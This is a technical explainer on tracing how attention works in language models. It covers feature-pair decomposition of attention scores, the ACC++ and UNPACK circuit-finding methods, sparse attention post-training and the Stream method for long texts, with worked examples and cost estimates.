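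Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, features for the first "Sally" have direct edges to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote it. The graph doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting" or "sad". The reason is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time, and the prompt ends with "Aunt" again. Researchers had already explained how small attention-only models make this kind of match, using what they call induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backward here.

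The multiple-choice question has the same problem. It asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that marks 1945 as correct.

A reader can often guess the missing step on short prompts like these, but this is much harder in a long text. In the notes for house guests, the graph might show an edge from "blue" in the first sentence to the answer, but not how the model found that sentence among 1,000 tokens.

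### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by breaking down the score that a head computes before it sets its attention weights. The query position is the one that attends, and the key position is the one it attends to. With x_q and x_k as the residual stream vectors at the two positions, the head's score is

S(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The formula is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is held constant. SAEs trained on the residual stream rewrite each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

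S(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with a constant or an error

Here i runs over the active features at the query position and j over those at the key position, a is a feature's activation, and d is its decoder vector. Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

In a variant of the first prompt, the aunt is called "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ends "Aunt Mary". Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the final "Mary", a "Mary" feature has an activation of 2 and an "aunt or uncle's name" feature has an activation of 3. At "Sue", a "token after Mary" feature has an activation of 4 and the "aunt or uncle's name" feature has an activation of 1. If the head's matrix gives a weight of 0.5 to the pairing of "Mary" with "token after Mary", 1 to the pairing of the two "aunt or uncle's name" activations, and zero to the mixed pairs, the attention score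 is 2 × 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 × 1 = 7. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that both matches raised the score and the mixed pairs contributed little.

#### Counting the pairs

If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. The constants and errors add about 400 terms. A prompt of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 pairs of positions, because each position can attend to itself and all earlier positions. The table below counts the terms for a model with 26 layers of eight heads, like Gemma 2 2B, assuming 100 active features in the residual stream at every layer.

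| | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of positions | 55 | 5,050 | 500,500 | 50 million |
| Attention scores, 208 heads | 11,440 | 1.05 million | 104 million | 10.4 billion |
| Feature pairs | 114 million | 10.5 billion | 1.04 trillion | 104 trillion |

At 100 tokens, a standard graph with 100 features per token across all layers has about 25 million possible edges, and there are about 400 times as many feature pairs as possible edges. This ratio hardly changes as the prompt gets longer, since both counts grow with the square of its length. Ameisen and colleagues had warned of a "quadratic explosion in complexity" as the number of features grows, since doubling the active features at each position quadruples the pairs.

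#### Keeping the result readable

Nobody needs to read all of these terms. Kamath and colleagues start from an edge in the graph that crosses between two positions and ask which heads carried it. A head's share of the edge, called its head loading, is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention weight

where v_s and v_t are the decoder vectors of the source and target features, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. The reader then opens only the heads with large loadings and sees their feature pairs sorted by size. Five heads would give 50,000 pairs. Adding up each feature's terms over all its partners shortens a head's list from 10,000 pairs to 200 features, although positive and negative terms can then cancel.

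The calculation for one head and two positions is small. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that produces these lists in real time for any pair of positions.

Head loadings are harder to compute in a transcoder graph because an edge there can span many layers. With eight heads per layer, a signal can take nine paths through each layer, including one that skips attention. Over ten layers, that makes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible paths. Long prompts add more, since a signal can pass through intermediate token positions on the way.

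Kamath and colleagues avoid this by building the graph from SAE features at every layer, with edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge passes through more than one layer of attention. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the edges may hold only for the particular prompt. The graph also needs nodes at every layer. At 100 features per layer, a 26-layer model would have 2,600 feature nodes per token, 11 times the 235 for Haiku's cross-layer transcoder.

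#### What the examples showed

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the method recovered both halves of the induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", some heads match "first name" features with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", which brings in the information that this name follows "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

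To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the attention scores of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

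In the multiple-choice question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of an option, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C supported this account. Tracing the features back another step explains little of why the model treats 1945 as correct, because most of that computation falls in error nodes.

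A third example suggests that some answers depend mainly on which heads are active. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features at "banana" that fed the two answers did not clearly explain the difference. But different heads carried the information, one set responding when the colour fits the object and another when it doesn't. Changing only the colour features that these heads read turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

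#### Competition between positions

These explanations concern a head's score for one position, while its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others. The softmax function turns scores into weights:

weight of k = e^S(q, k) / Σ_j e^S(q, j)

Suppose the correct position has an attention score of 8 and every other position has a score of 0. It gets 99.7% of the attention in a 10-token prompt, 97% at 100 tokens, 75% at 1,000 and 23% at 10,000. The feature pairs behind the score of 8 would be identical in all four cases, so they couldn't explain why the model finds the correct position in a short prompt but misses it in a long one.

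A full explanation would also cover the competing positions, which in a 1,000-token prompt means up to 10 million feature pairs for a single head and query position. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for these pairs, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also leave the role of word order for later work, although it may matter in a long text that mentions several aunts.

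*HeadVis* also shows that a list of feature pairs from one example doesn't give a head's general rule. One head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and its feature pairs suggest that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

The other caution comes from a text about a trip to Zambia, in which a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Explaining one attention link can therefore require explaining another, and a long text can contain long chains of these links.

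Grouping similar pairs may shorten the lists. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

### Following attention back from a single forward pass

Two methods from 2026 follow such chains automatically. Both work on the original model, so they need no transcoder, and each takes its data from one forward pass. However, their nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, which usually do many unrelated things.

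Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, call their method ACC++. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. Whenever a head in the trace attends from one position to another, the program looks for the earlier components that caused it to:

1. Split the head's W_QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. These come from a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition.
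2. Treat each earlier component's output along each direction as a possible cause. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, with 64 directions and about 144 earlier components, this gives roughly 9,200 candidates on the query side.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove them from the top, recomputing the weights each time, until the weight on the chosen position falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

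The program then repeats this for the heads it has just found. It recomputes the attention weights over all positions, so it accounts for competition between positions, which a breakdown of the score alone does not.

The resulting graphs are small. On the indirect-object task, which uses sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, graphs for Gemma 2 2B average 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. A language model also described what passes along each edge. Its descriptions were reliably better than chance for 63% of edges in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B, so the graphs may become harder to read in larger models.

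*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that divides credit for the output among earlier components, then divides each component's credit again, until all of it reaches the prompt's tokens. At an attention head, UNPACK splits the credit three ways, among the information the head carried and the query and key that made it attend.

The basic step takes on the order of L²Hn score calculations for L layers, H heads per layer and n tokens, so the number of calculations grows linearly with prompt length. The number of paths grows much faster, because each step back multiplies it by roughly the number of components times the number of tokens. With 100 components, two steps back give about 2 million paths for a 15-token prompt and 10 billion for a 1,000-token prompt.

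UNPACK therefore drops paths with little credit, which could remove most of the explanation when many weak contributions add up. Dropping paths doesn't change the total credit for each token, because UNPACK computes those totals separately, without listing paths.

On 100 indirect-object prompts, UNPACK gave the correct name more credit than any other token 97% of the time in GPT-2 small, and every time in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is a strong result, but all the tests use this one short task. Chen and colleagues also report that MLPs and early heads receive a lot of credit just because many paths pass through them. More paths would presumably make this problem worse.

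### Training a model to attend to fewer positions

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study first released in December 2025, retrain existing models to use far fewer attention connections. Each pair of positions in each head gets a gate that is either open or closed, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. The head's own query and key vectors determine the probability that the gate is open. Training then solves

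minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to CE ≤ τ

where CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token and τ is a target close to the original model's loss. The pressure to close gates rises while the model meets the target and eases when it doesn't.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
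| Connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

For OLMo-7B, 0.44% is about 580 connections per head in a 512-token text, or roughly one per token. The loss corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

Circuits in the retrained models were much smaller. On a copying task, 9 heads explained 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer after retraining, compared with 61 before. Across the other tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges.

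The study also built attribution graphs for GPT-2, using cross-layer transcoders trained on the original and retrained models. To find which attention connections carry an edge, the program blocks one connection at a time and measures how much of the edge disappears. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a nine-token prompt has 6,480 connections to test, and a 1,000-token prompt would have 72 million. In the retrained model, the program can skip every connection whose gate is closed, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16 times fewer connections and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model.

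These savings apply only to explaining attention. Building the graph would take as many backward passes as before unless the retrained model also had fewer active features.

#### A different model to explain

The main drawback is that the graph explains the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, only 40–50% were the same. For individual connections the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They expected this, since their aim is a model that is easier to understand. But someone who wants to know why a deployed model gave a particular answer would learn little from a retrained copy, unless the copy itself was deployed.

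Some evidence suggests that the training works on longer texts. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with an 8,192-token window kept about 0.4% of its connections and found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary version given the same extra training. At that length, 0.4% is about 134,000 connections per head, or 16 per token. If the share stays constant as texts get longer, the number of connections grows with the square of the length. The study describes this test as preliminary and did not trace any circuits in the model.

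### Finding attention links in texts of up to 20,000 tokens

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for the few attention links the model needs on a given text. Storing every attention pattern soon becomes impossible as the text gets longer. At 100,000 tokens, one head's pattern takes 20 GB at 16 bits, so the 272 heads of Gemma 3 4B would need 5.4 TB (the paper gives 3.84 TB).

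Stream groups the text into blocks, typically of 32 tokens. For each block of queries, it divides the earlier text into k stretches, splits each in half, scores each half using a sample of its keys, and keeps the k highest-scoring halves. It repeats this until each stretch is a single block. For a text of T tokens, time grows as T log T and memory grows in proportion to T. The program then searches for the smallest k at which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

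The experiments used much longer texts than those behind any attribution graph described so far. Stream removed 97–99% of the links on written reasoning of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a small DeepSeek model. In Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90–96% of the links on texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with one hidden fact, and the link to the fact survived. But removing 96% at 20,000 tokens still leaves about 8 million links per head, or some 8,000 pairs of blocks.

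For a 1,000-token text, Rosser and colleagues compared the links kept at k = 6, where the model found the fact, with those at k = 3, where it didn't. The difference showed two routes from the fact to the answer, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks.

Stream traces attention links between blocks of text at each layer, whereas a feature graph links features. It also ignores the MLPs. For the notes to house guests, it might show that information passed from the first sentence to the last word, but not that the information was "blue" or what the model did with it. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the links, and two matching tokens are a weak test of whether the model is still working in the same way. A fixed k also removes a larger share of links late in the text, where there are more blocks to choose from. With heavier pruning, the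 model failed to find facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens.

Stream could still help choose which positions to include in a feature graph, though Rosser and colleagues don't try this. The influence from omitted positions would show whether Stream had missed an important one.
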